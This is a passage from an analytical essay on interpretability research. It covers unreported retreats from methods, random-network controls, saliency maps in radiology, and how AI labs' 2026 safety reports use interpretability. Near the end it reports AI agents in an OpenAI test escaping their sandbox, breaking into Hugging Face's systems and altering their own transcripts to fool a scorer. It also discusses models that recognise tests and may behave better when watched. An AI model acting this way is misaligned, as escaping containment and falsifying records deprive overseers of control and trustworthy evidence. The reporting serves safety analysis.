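Researchers also have little to gain from reporting failures. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result as an experiment that cannot reject the usual null hypothesis, and distinguishes failures of new methods from failures of existing ones. It argues that publishing almost only positive results biases the literature and gives researchers bad incentives. A researcher whose new method fails can leave it out of the next paper without anyone outside the team knowing.

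Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the big machine learning conferences have no editorial boards that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors to attach a correction. Their examples include Doc2Vec, a text-processing method with nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Another researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned rival. He documented the finding only on Twitter because he thought the community would not value a paper about it.

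Schaeffer's team acknowledges relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of the refutations it cites are its own. There is also a counterexample within interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and *Attention is not Explanation* became two of the field's best-known papers, so researchers can evidently earn a reputation by refuting a popular method. They get much less recognition for a modest null result or a note withdrawing their own claim, and those are the documents most often missing.

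### Newcomers and neighbouring fields

Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Someone who joined in 2023 and began by training SAEs never held a view about single neurons that they could withdraw. A field growing this quickly can change its methods without anyone hiding a change of mind, but a smaller share of its researchers then remember why the methods changed.

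The separation between language researchers and the newer mechanistic community has a similar effect, because people can't respond to criticism they haven't read. Outsiders can mistake this for a refusal to answer, when the two groups may just have read different work. The separation explains missing citations better than it explains the behaviour of people such as Nanda and Olah, who knew the criticisms well.

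### Deference to prominent people

The commenter who wrote about quiet pivots also blamed a culture of "genius worship", citing Olah as the example, and called the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable. Many readers disagreed, which surprised the commenter. In an older post, forum user Dan H complained of "overly deferential patterns" among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worked on AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* offers some outside support for the idea that prominence mattered. It calls Olah a superstar and says tens of millions of dollars poured into the field after early successes with learned features.

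This evidence is thin. The two complaints apparently come from the same person, and a researcher can be famous without anyone being afraid to contradict him. There is also evidence to the contrary, since some of the field's most prominent people made its clearest public reversals. Nanda explained what his team had got wrong about SAEs, and Cammarata withdrew an example that he and Olah had made famous.

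Junior researchers might instead stay silent out of deference. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that when junior researchers fail to reproduce a renowned laboratory's work, they can face unfair criticism and come to doubt themselves. Well-known researchers can usually admit a mistake without losing their job or audience, but a student who reports that a famous method doesn't work may first have to prove that the failure wasn't their own fault. If this happens often in interpretability, there would be little evidence of it, because the students would never publish their results.

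### Four premises about harm

None of this shows that silence does any damage. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. When researchers drop an assumption without saying why, other people never learn their reasons.
2. Without those reasons, the inventors of the next method make the same error.
3. Newcomers spend time on approaches that experienced researchers already know to be dead ends.
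4. Researchers may drop sound ideas too, because nobody has to show that an idea failed before leaving it.

If the four premises are true, leaving retreats unstated slows research even when every retreat was correct. The cases support some of the premises much more strongly than others.

### Reasons that only the authors know

Some reasons are known only to the people who did the work. One of the 13 statements in the psychology project came from Christopher Chabris, who had co-written a 1992 study of chess masters. He disclosed that he and his co-author had analysed the data in many ways and reported the most favourable result, which nobody could have learned from the paper. They had tried several rules for removing outliers and chosen an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis.

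Interpretability has had at least one comparable gap. SmoothGrad's public code included an undocumented squaring step, and readers learned of it because Hooker and colleagues mentioned it while reporting their own tests.

The reasons for the larger retreats are mostly on record. Anyone can read why critics objected to saliency maps, attention weights and SAEs, but later readers tend to misremember the scope of the objections, as happened with the 2019 papers on attention.

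### Dead salmon and random networks

The second premise is that errors return. One that certainly has is accepting an explanation because it looks sensible, without checking whether the same procedure would produce an equally sensible one where there is nothing to explain. The brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotions showed why this check is needed.

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. They collected examples from feature attribution, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which tries to match a network's parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm. In each example, researchers got plausible explanations from networks with random weights.

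They also ran a small experiment like the dead salmon study. They replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests, but chance alone doesn't explain the probe's success. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" help predict whether a review is positive. The probe had therefore picked up information about the text, but nothing that the network had learned.

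Their remedy is to compare each result with the results from many randomised copies of the network. Suppose a researcher makes $B$ random copies, runs the same analysis on each, and finds that $k$ of them score at least as well as the real network. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

If 7 of 100 random copies match or beat the real network, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, so the result would fail the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, $p$ is about 0.01.

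Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three kinds of probe, and it changed the conclusions in different ways:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of a review far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. The later layers did show a growing advantage over the copies, so a larger experiment might find a difference.
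- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies at identifying nouns, verbs and so on. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it comes directly from the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.
- **Geography.** The researchers tried to predict the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia 160M, a small language model. The numbers representing the words already explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers the trained model was clearly better, so it had learned something about geography beyond what the words provided.

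The geography result shows that the test doesn't reject everything. The test separates what the model computes from what was already in its input, which a comparison with random guessing cannot do.

The history of this control fits the argument about silence poorly. Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests for saliency maps in 2018, and by 2019 language researchers had shown that probes could succeed on random embeddings. In 2021 Yonatan Belinkov and two co-authors discussed comparing a probe with one trained on random embeddings. Researchers brought SAEs to language models in 2023, but Heap and colleagues did not publish their comparison with random transformers until 2025. The error returned even though the earlier version was one of the most widely discussed results in the field. The separation between communities and the lack of any journal or conference requirement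 for the control explain the delay better than silence does.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

A second error recurs because the problem is hard, regardless of what researchers have said about it. Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with a small system in which two parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1.

Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit responsible for this behaviour by switching parts off. With $B$ off, $A$ alone reproduces the output perfectly, so $A$ looks like the complete mechanism. With $A$ off, the same is true of $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Two teams could publish contradictory circuits, each with a perfect faithfulness score.

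Setting individual parts to particular values settles the question. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the real system outputs 1, whereas someone who believed that only $B$ mattered would have predicted 0. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the theory that only $A$ matters in the same way, so only the account that includes both parts fits the results.

Researchers had already met this problem in the saturated function used to criticise gradients and in the attention experiments that removed whole sentences. Comparing the results with random networks wouldn't help in any of these cases, because the trained network really contains several sufficient causes. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper difficulty and recommend reporting all the explanations that fit rather than picking one.

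### What newcomers inherit

There is some evidence for the third premise. In 2024 Bushnaq, Gao and Nanda agreed in a comment thread that the usual scores for SAEs were misleading or hard to interpret. A student who read only papers that year would have found many comparisons of reconstruction scores and could easily have missed the thread. DeepMind's team warned others against competing on these scores in March 2025. It is unknown how many people spent the months in between trying to improve scores that insiders already distrusted.

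A better-documented example comes from reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. In 2021 researchers re-evaluated methods from more than 16 prominent papers, some six years old, and concluded that many were not the improvements their authors had reported. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as a valuable correction that came after the field had lost a lot of time.

Public retreats can also mislead newcomers. One commenter on the December 2025 post worried that the next generation of AI safety researchers would give up on fundamental understanding "before they even know what they've given up on". Older researchers who had lost hope, he wrote, at least knew what they had been aiming for. He worried that newcomers would assume understanding is out of reach without considering the evidence for that conclusion.

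### Neurons and the cost of a missing baseline

The fourth premise has the best support. Researchers had good reasons in 2023 to doubt that single neurons were useful units, and published them. But they stopped routinely checking whether the replacement was better, without much discussion. When Arora and colleagues made the comparison properly in 2026, neurons did as well as SAE entries.

Researchers could have run a version of this comparison earlier, since it needed no new theory, although it did benefit from a newer gradient method. A statement such as "we no longer compare with neurons because they lost on these tests" might have prompted someone to check the tests. So the clearest harm in this history came from leaving out the comparison with neurons, which nobody had thought important enough to announce.

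### The case for moving on

Refuting a method properly can take far more work than abandoning it. Hooker and colleagues had to retrain image classifiers five times for every condition in their benchmark. In *leogao's shortform*, Leo Gao offers rules of thumb from experience that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work and that most techniques look good only when compared with a weak baseline. If that is roughly right, researchers who documented every failure would have little time for anything else. DeepMind's December post similarly advises moving on to another approach or problem when a researcher can't find a proxy task to validate an insight.

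This is a good argument against demanding a refutation of every abandoned idea, but a weaker one against asking for a short explanation. Rohrer and colleagues point out that researchers can often correct their own work with far less effort than outsiders can, because they already know how it was done. A team needs no new experiments to write a paragraph explaining that it tried an idea for three months and why it stopped. Such a paragraph would be reasonable to expect when other people have built on the idea, but unnecessary if the idea never left the team.

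Another objection is that old tools often keep some legitimate use, so a dramatic withdrawal would be misleading. Gradients became useful for estimating the effects of activation patching, and attention patterns for describing steps in a circuit. DeepMind's team mentioned a contrary result even in the post explaining its disappointment with SAEs. SAEs seemed better than other methods for building classifiers that detect personal information, though they did worse when the researchers looked only at English data. Saying "SAEs don't work" would have been simpler but less accurate.

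The last objection is that interpretability researchers have published plenty of criticism of their own field. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's essay for AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), inadvertently supports this. It lists five disappointments: images generated to show what neurons detect, saliency maps, BERT neuron labels that changed between datasets, a months-long circuit analysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and SAEs. It concludes that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders and researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic work. For most of these failures, its evidence comes from papers and posts by interpretability researchers.

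Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation can't capture a model whose weights fill terabytes, and that any summary will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against relying on a complete and readable account of a model, but not against looking for a single useful mechanism. Their history is less precise than the research it draws on. They say saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a model's layers, and illustrate this with guided backpropagation, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed that test because their maps did change.

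Three months later, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommended judging the field "claim by claim" instead of dismissing it. He listed cases where studying neural networks had helped improve them. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to design a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also thought people dismiss unfashionable subjects too readily, and noted that neural networks were once unfashionable.

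On safety, however, Potts conceded that he still had no success story to point to. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to find a circuit. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term.

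The two essays disagree more about what counts as success than about the evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge each method by what its promoters promised, while Potts asks whether it produced anything useful. Potts also has a stake in the dispute because he works on interpretability, as does Hendrycks, who helped develop representation engineering, the alternative his essay recommends. Representation engineering looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons instead of tracing circuits.

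A better example for Potts's argument appeared soon afterwards, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and found misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. DeepMind's team wrote that they couldn't think of another method likely to work better. But the intervention used one direction in activation space, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted than to a full account of a mechanism.

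Readers can't judge a field claim by claim unless they know which claims its researchers still hold. They can easily find published criticism of SAEs, but they can't tell from it whether the researchers who once hoped to list all of a model's features still expect to.

### Contradicted claims in medicine

In medicine, claims can keep attracting favourable citations even after a prominent and decisive contradiction. In 1993 two widely cited studies suggested that vitamin E protects people against heart disease, but large randomised trials later contradicted them. Tatsioni and colleagues (2007), in *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature*, found that half of the articles citing the original studies in 2005 were still favourable. They found a similar pattern for beta-carotene, which a 1981 article had proposed as protection against cancer. Trials contradicted this between 1994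 and 1996, yet 62.5 percent of the articles citing the original in 2006 were favourable.

The articles that defended vitamin E often gave reasons, such as differences between the patients in the studies, while those that favoured beta-carotene did not discuss the contradicting evidence. Interpretability has examples of both. The legal researchers who presented attention weights as explanations cited the objections and answered them, but many applied papers use saliency maps without mentioning that critics have questioned what the maps show.

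Selective citation is part of the problem. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined 62 reviews published between 1969 and 1984 on whether people with heart disease benefit from changing the fats in their diet. Four randomised trials had tested this, and only one supported it. That trial received 57 citations, while the other three received 32, 17 and 15. Only nine reviews cited all four trials, and 27 cited just one. A reader who relied on a single review could easily have missed most of the evidence.

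Medical researchers had randomised trials that measured whether patients got ill, an advantage interpretability researchers lack. If contradicted claims survive for a decade even with such trials, announcing a retreat in a blog post is unlikely to be enough. Critics of quiet pivots may be asking for too little, since a public statement helps only the people who see it.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

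Psychologists responded to their crisis of unreliable findings partly through preregistration, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results. An interpretability team could similarly state in advance what result would lead it to abandon an assumption. For example, it might announce that it will stop treating neurons as units of meaning if descriptions of randomly chosen neurons predict activity no better than descriptions of random directions do.

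DeepMind's work on SAEs gives some evidence that predictions of this kind are useful. The team learned more from its failed prediction about SAE probes and unfamiliar prompts than from months of improving reconstruction scores. In the December post, the team also admits it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested. The team learned something from both failed predictions, though only the first was tested by an experiment designed for that purpose.

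Proxy tasks can fail as tests too. DeepMind's team calls them fragile and warns against optimising for them blindly, because a method can do well on a task for the wrong reasons. For instance, a steering vector that stops a model from saying "I don't know" may have changed the model's confidence or just disrupted its ability to produce that phrase.

### Making random controls routine

Comparing the real network with random ones takes little compute for many methods. Twenty random copies are enough to reach a $p$ of 1/21, or just under 0.05, if none of them matches the real network. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers at a time, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels, and each control tests something different. Checking SAEs takes more compute because researchers have to train a new one for each random network.

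The probing experiments show that such controls can change conclusions, which is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies. But the controls catch only one kind of error. Even pure noise can pass the randomisation test for saliency maps. Researchers can also misread a control's result, as happened in the back pain study. Méloux and colleagues sensibly exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, but this leaves a gap if researchers later present an exploratory finding as established.

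### Places to publish failures

Conferences have started to make room for negative results. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made a long-running reproducibility challenge an official track. The announcement, *MLRC 2026*, says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, whose area chairs can also nominate papers they have accepted. The submission window closed on 30 September 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will change what researchers write.

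Checking reproducibility would have addressed only some of the problems in interpretability. The dispute over attention weights, for example, was mostly about how to interpret the results. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a broader "refutations and critiques" track that would suit such cases better. It would accept critiques of results that are correct but misleadingly presented, as well as researchers' criticisms of their own work, and would let the original authors take part in the review. They suggest a pilot first, since nobody has shown that such a track would work at a large conference.

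Changing what researchers respect may matter as much as giving them somewhere to publish. *Correction notices in psychology* observes that psychologists were once unenthusiastic about replication studies but have gradually come to accept them, and hopes that corrections will follow. Rohrer and colleagues think fears about reputation may be exaggerated, because several psychologists who corrected themselves received a warm response. That is encouraging, but those who chose to speak may have had the least to lose.

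A correction also has to reach the people who read the original. Rohrer and colleagues describe a German newspaper that reported a psychological finding in January 2018 without knowing that a later paper had corrected it. The journalist published her own correction within a month of finding out. Rohrer and colleagues recommend linking every reassessment to the original article, both in databases and on the publisher's website. Interpretability teams that publish on their own sites could do this immediately by adding a dated note to the top of an old post.

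The vitamin E study gives some reason to expect this would help. The odds of being favourable to vitamin E were about 94 percent lower for articles from 2005 that also cited the main contradicting trial than for articles from 1997. Part of that difference may exist because authors who already doubted vitamin E had more reason to cite the trial.

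## What doctors, regulators and safety decision-makers rely on

A software developer, rather than the radiologist, usually chooses the method behind a heat map shown next to a chest X-ray. The developer may have found the method in a medical paper that took it from a computer vision paper. The medical researchers and the developer may each have copied the method without its caveats, and any later criticism has to reach the researchers, the developer and the radiologist separately.

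Interpretability researchers published their clearest recent changes of direction on sites that other researchers read but that a hospital's purchasing manager has no reason to visit. Nanda and colleagues posted theirs on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, and Anthropic's interpretability team published its own on the site where it shares technical papers.

People who apply these methods often choose them for reasons other than the research behind them. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked why they had picked a method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 said it had rigorous research behind it. A method can therefore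 remain popular and easy to install long after researchers have stopped trusting it.

### Eight maps on two sets of X-rays

Julius Adebayo, who led the work on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, helped bring the criticism to medicine. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which he wrote with Arun, Gaw and colleagues, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some showing a collapsed lung, and the other had 14,863, some showing pneumonia.

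They first tested whether the maps highlighted the diseased area. Their score combines the share of the highlighted area that is diseased with the share of the diseased area that is highlighted, and a perfect map scores 1. They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with a single picture that averaged the outlines doctors had drawn on other patients' X-rays.

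| Way of locating the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst map (integrated gradients, smoothed) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient, so it only shows where these diseases tend to appear. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only map that did significantly better than this outline. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and the smoothed versions of both did significantly worse than it at finding collapsed lungs.

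A faithful map can score badly on this test. Suppose a classifier recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and get a low score, but it would also give the hospital a useful warning. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that saliency maps were never meant to outline disease, but tested them on this task because clinical researchers were using them for it. They recommended that anyone who wants to locate disease use a network trained to do so.

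The randomisation test gave almost the reverse of Adebayo's results on ordinary photos. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on the photos, passed on both sets of X-rays, and plain gradients failed on the collapsed-lung X-rays. The definition of a pass probably explains much of this. A method passed if its maps before and after randomising the network were less alike than its maps for two different patients. Suppose one method's maps for two patients have a similarity of 0.6. It passes if its maps before and after randomisation have a similarity of 0.5. A method with speckled maps might have a similarity of only 0.2 between patients, so it would fail at 0.3 even though randomisation had changed its map more. XRAI, the best at finding disease, failed on both sets.

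Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where identical maps score 1, XRAI's maps for collapsed lungs scored 0.64 and SmoothGrad's only 0.18, while two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.98. They conceded that the classifiers' maps need not match, since the two classifiers may have relied on different evidence, in which case the maps should differ. But a doctor could see a very different map after the vendor retrains the software and be unable to tell whether the classifier now relied on different evidence.

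All eight methods failed at least one of the four tests.

### When the classifier fails and the map stays the same

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a later study that compared the maps with people. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the correct answers, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. The researchers then tested seven saliency methods.

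Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the right answers was on average 24 percent lower than the radiologists'. The shortfall reached 76 percent for lung lesions, and the maps did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On two of the ten findings, though, they did significantly better than the radiologists. The oddest result was for medical devices visible in the image. The classifier was excellent at detecting them, yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only about 36 percent of cases. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier was relying on other parts of the image or the map was wrong, which is what a doctor would want to learn from the map.

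In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested a commercial prototype, which is closer to the situation in a clinic. They altered chest X-rays in ways that reduced a standard measure of the prototype's accuracy by 8.6 percent but did not affect its saliency maps. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8 percent of the time. This is the most worrying of the three results for patients, because one reason to show a doctor the map is to help her notice when the classifier has gone wrong, and here neither the map nor the image gave her much help.

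### The warnings reached radiologists

This criticism spread beyond machine learning. Harvard explained the 2022 study in plain language, and Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reported it for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quoting the researchers' view that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". A year earlier, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors had argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of an image influenced the classifier, but the doctor has to guess what in that part mattered, and her guess may reflect what she already believed. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended testing models thoroughly instead of relying on explanations.

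Medical researchers kept using saliency maps, some of them cautiously. In 2024, *Development and validation of a deep learning model* presented a model that screens immigrants and refugees bound for the United States for tuberculosis. It used Grad-CAM and XRAI on a small selection of X-rays, but called this step primarily exploratory because nobody had marked where the disease was. In January 2026, *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* said that methods combining activations with gradients had become more common in medical image analysis. A month later, *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* extended SmoothGrad and a successor to Grad-CAM to explain how a model finds one lesion among many. It also noted that earlier work had used information from the maps to improve lesion detection, a use that doesn't depend on a doctor's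 judgement.

Researchers can draw different conclusions when a map fails a test. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper offers attention maps from its own model as the better explanation, so it replaces one disputed assumption with another. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports a measure on which Grad-CAM and XRAI scored below a random mask on chest X-rays. It advises caution about the measure because the result disagreed with what the researchers saw in the maps. The measure may well be faulty, but a map can look plausible without being faithful to the model.

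A map that disagrees with medical knowledge can also be an accurate picture of a bad classifier. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) examined classifiers that diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. On the researchers' own images, most maps highlighted the same parts of the optic disc that doctors look at. On images from elsewhere, the classifiers became less accurate and this agreement disappeared. The researchers suspected that the two changes were connected, but noted that saturation can also distort gradient-based maps.

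There is much less evidence on the most important question, whether the maps change doctors' decisions. Arun and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians did no better with the model's prediction and a saliency map than with the prediction alone, and another in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. Doctors can apparently like a map even when it doesn't help them. If these results are typical, the maps do little to improve diagnosis, but they could still make people more willing to buy and trust the software.

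### Laws that ask for an explanation but name no method

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act (2024) require transparency or explanation without naming a technique for providing it, such as saliency maps or attention weights. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026, so the timetable for both articles may have changed.

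A law written this way doesn't go out of date when a method does. But it leaves the choice of method to the company, and a bank could comply in good faith by using a technique that researchers have stopped trusting. If the bank uses integrated gradients, for instance, a rejected applicant may learn how much her income counted but not whether earning more would help, because of the limit Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

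A counterfactual explanation would serve the applicant better. It gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision, and the bank can check it by rerunning the model with that change. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it as an example of an explanation with a precise, testable goal, but add that it can be perfectly faithful and still useless, for instance if the applicant would have had to be younger.

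Legal duties do not yet seem to drive most people's use of these methods. Only 3 of the 34 people surveyed named regulatory compliance as a goal. The sample is far too small to represent banks or hospitals, but it shows no sign that the law is leading users towards better-tested explanations.

### An MRI scan for AI

Safety decision-makers are in a different position from doctors, because the companies that train the most capable models also employ many of the leading interpretability researchers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of that research to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's inner workings. He hoped such a check-up would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and he thought it likely to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases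 its most capable models.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also called the scan a long-run aspiration, wrote that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts probably present in a model, and worried that AI was advancing too quickly for interpretability to catch up. He opposed laws requiring companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what those laws should specify.

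His evidence included an exercise in which one team secretly planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools effectively. That shows the tools can help people search for a fault they know exists. A scan that clears a model for release would have to find faults that nobody planted, and find them reliably enough for a clean result to be evidence that the model has none.

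Amodei's essay appeared a month after Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He presented SAEs as the discovery that got the field moving again, and his main text does not mention those results. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* then repeated his message to companies deciding which language models to use. A manager who followed only the business press would have had a much more hopeful view of the method than someone who had read the DeepMind post. Amodei hid nothing, since DeepMind's doubts were public and he may have disagreed with them. But his audience was far larger than DeepMind's, and most of his readers probably did not know that another leading laboratory had reached a less favourable conclusion.

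By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors based on interpretability tools, though Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company's deadline of "by 2027" was then a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether it meant the start or the end of that year.

### What the safety reports of 2026 rest on

Interpretability plays a smaller part in Anthropic's recent safety documents than the essay predicted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from eight main claims that the risk from misaligned models is limited. One is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed flaw that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how the current models were trained, and an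 alignment assessment. None of the eight claims mentions interpretability in its heading, although an alignment assessment can draw on it. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change was therefore based on observed behaviour rather than on findings about a model's internals.

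Interpretability has a clearer role in checking whether the tests themselves can be trusted. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for whether the model had privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts tied this awareness to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

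cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model acts better when it suspects a test, the audit is too optimistic, and the 43 percent doesn't show by how much. This is a fair request, because Anthropic had made such an estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even so, using uncertain tools to cast doubt on a test is much safer than using them to declare a model sound. If the readouts are wrong, the first use causes some unnecessary worry, while the second could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. So far, Anthropic's published use of it has mostly been of the safer kind. *Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives outsiders a similar warning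 about monitoring in general, stating that many of the techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

### An investigation without interpretability

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the two organisations worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

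The agents had a reason to tamper with those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. They researched how to edit or delete them, and METR found successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

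The problem in this case was that the investigators had no independent check on the agents' own account, not that anyone used a discredited method. Henry attributes this partly to immature tools, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working through long tasks. OpenAI also had a simpler safeguard, a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running at the time. OpenAI said it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

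### How much harm an unused explanation can do

A wrong explanation can't do much damage if people ignore it. Moshkovitz and colleagues claim that people usually do ignore explanations, and that developers often generate them and then discard them without acting on them. Of the 34 respondents to their survey, 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, but 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

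Increasing trust was among the most common goals for explanations. Twenty respondents wanted this, and 8 had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. The resulting harm could go unnoticed because an explanation can increase trust without changing any step that a survey would record. For example, a doctor who would have looked at an X-ray twice may look only once because the map highlighted the correct lung.

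Rare effects can also add up. Suppose a hospital's software reads 50,000 X-rays a year, and the heat map changes the doctor's decision in 1 percent of cases. If the map is misleading in a fifth of those, it contributes to 100 wrong decisions a year.

Measuring the real figure would take experiments with people who use explanations, which machine learning researchers rarely run. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining models, published at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11 percent included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent, so the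 exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 77 and 11 percent is probably too large for such errors to explain.

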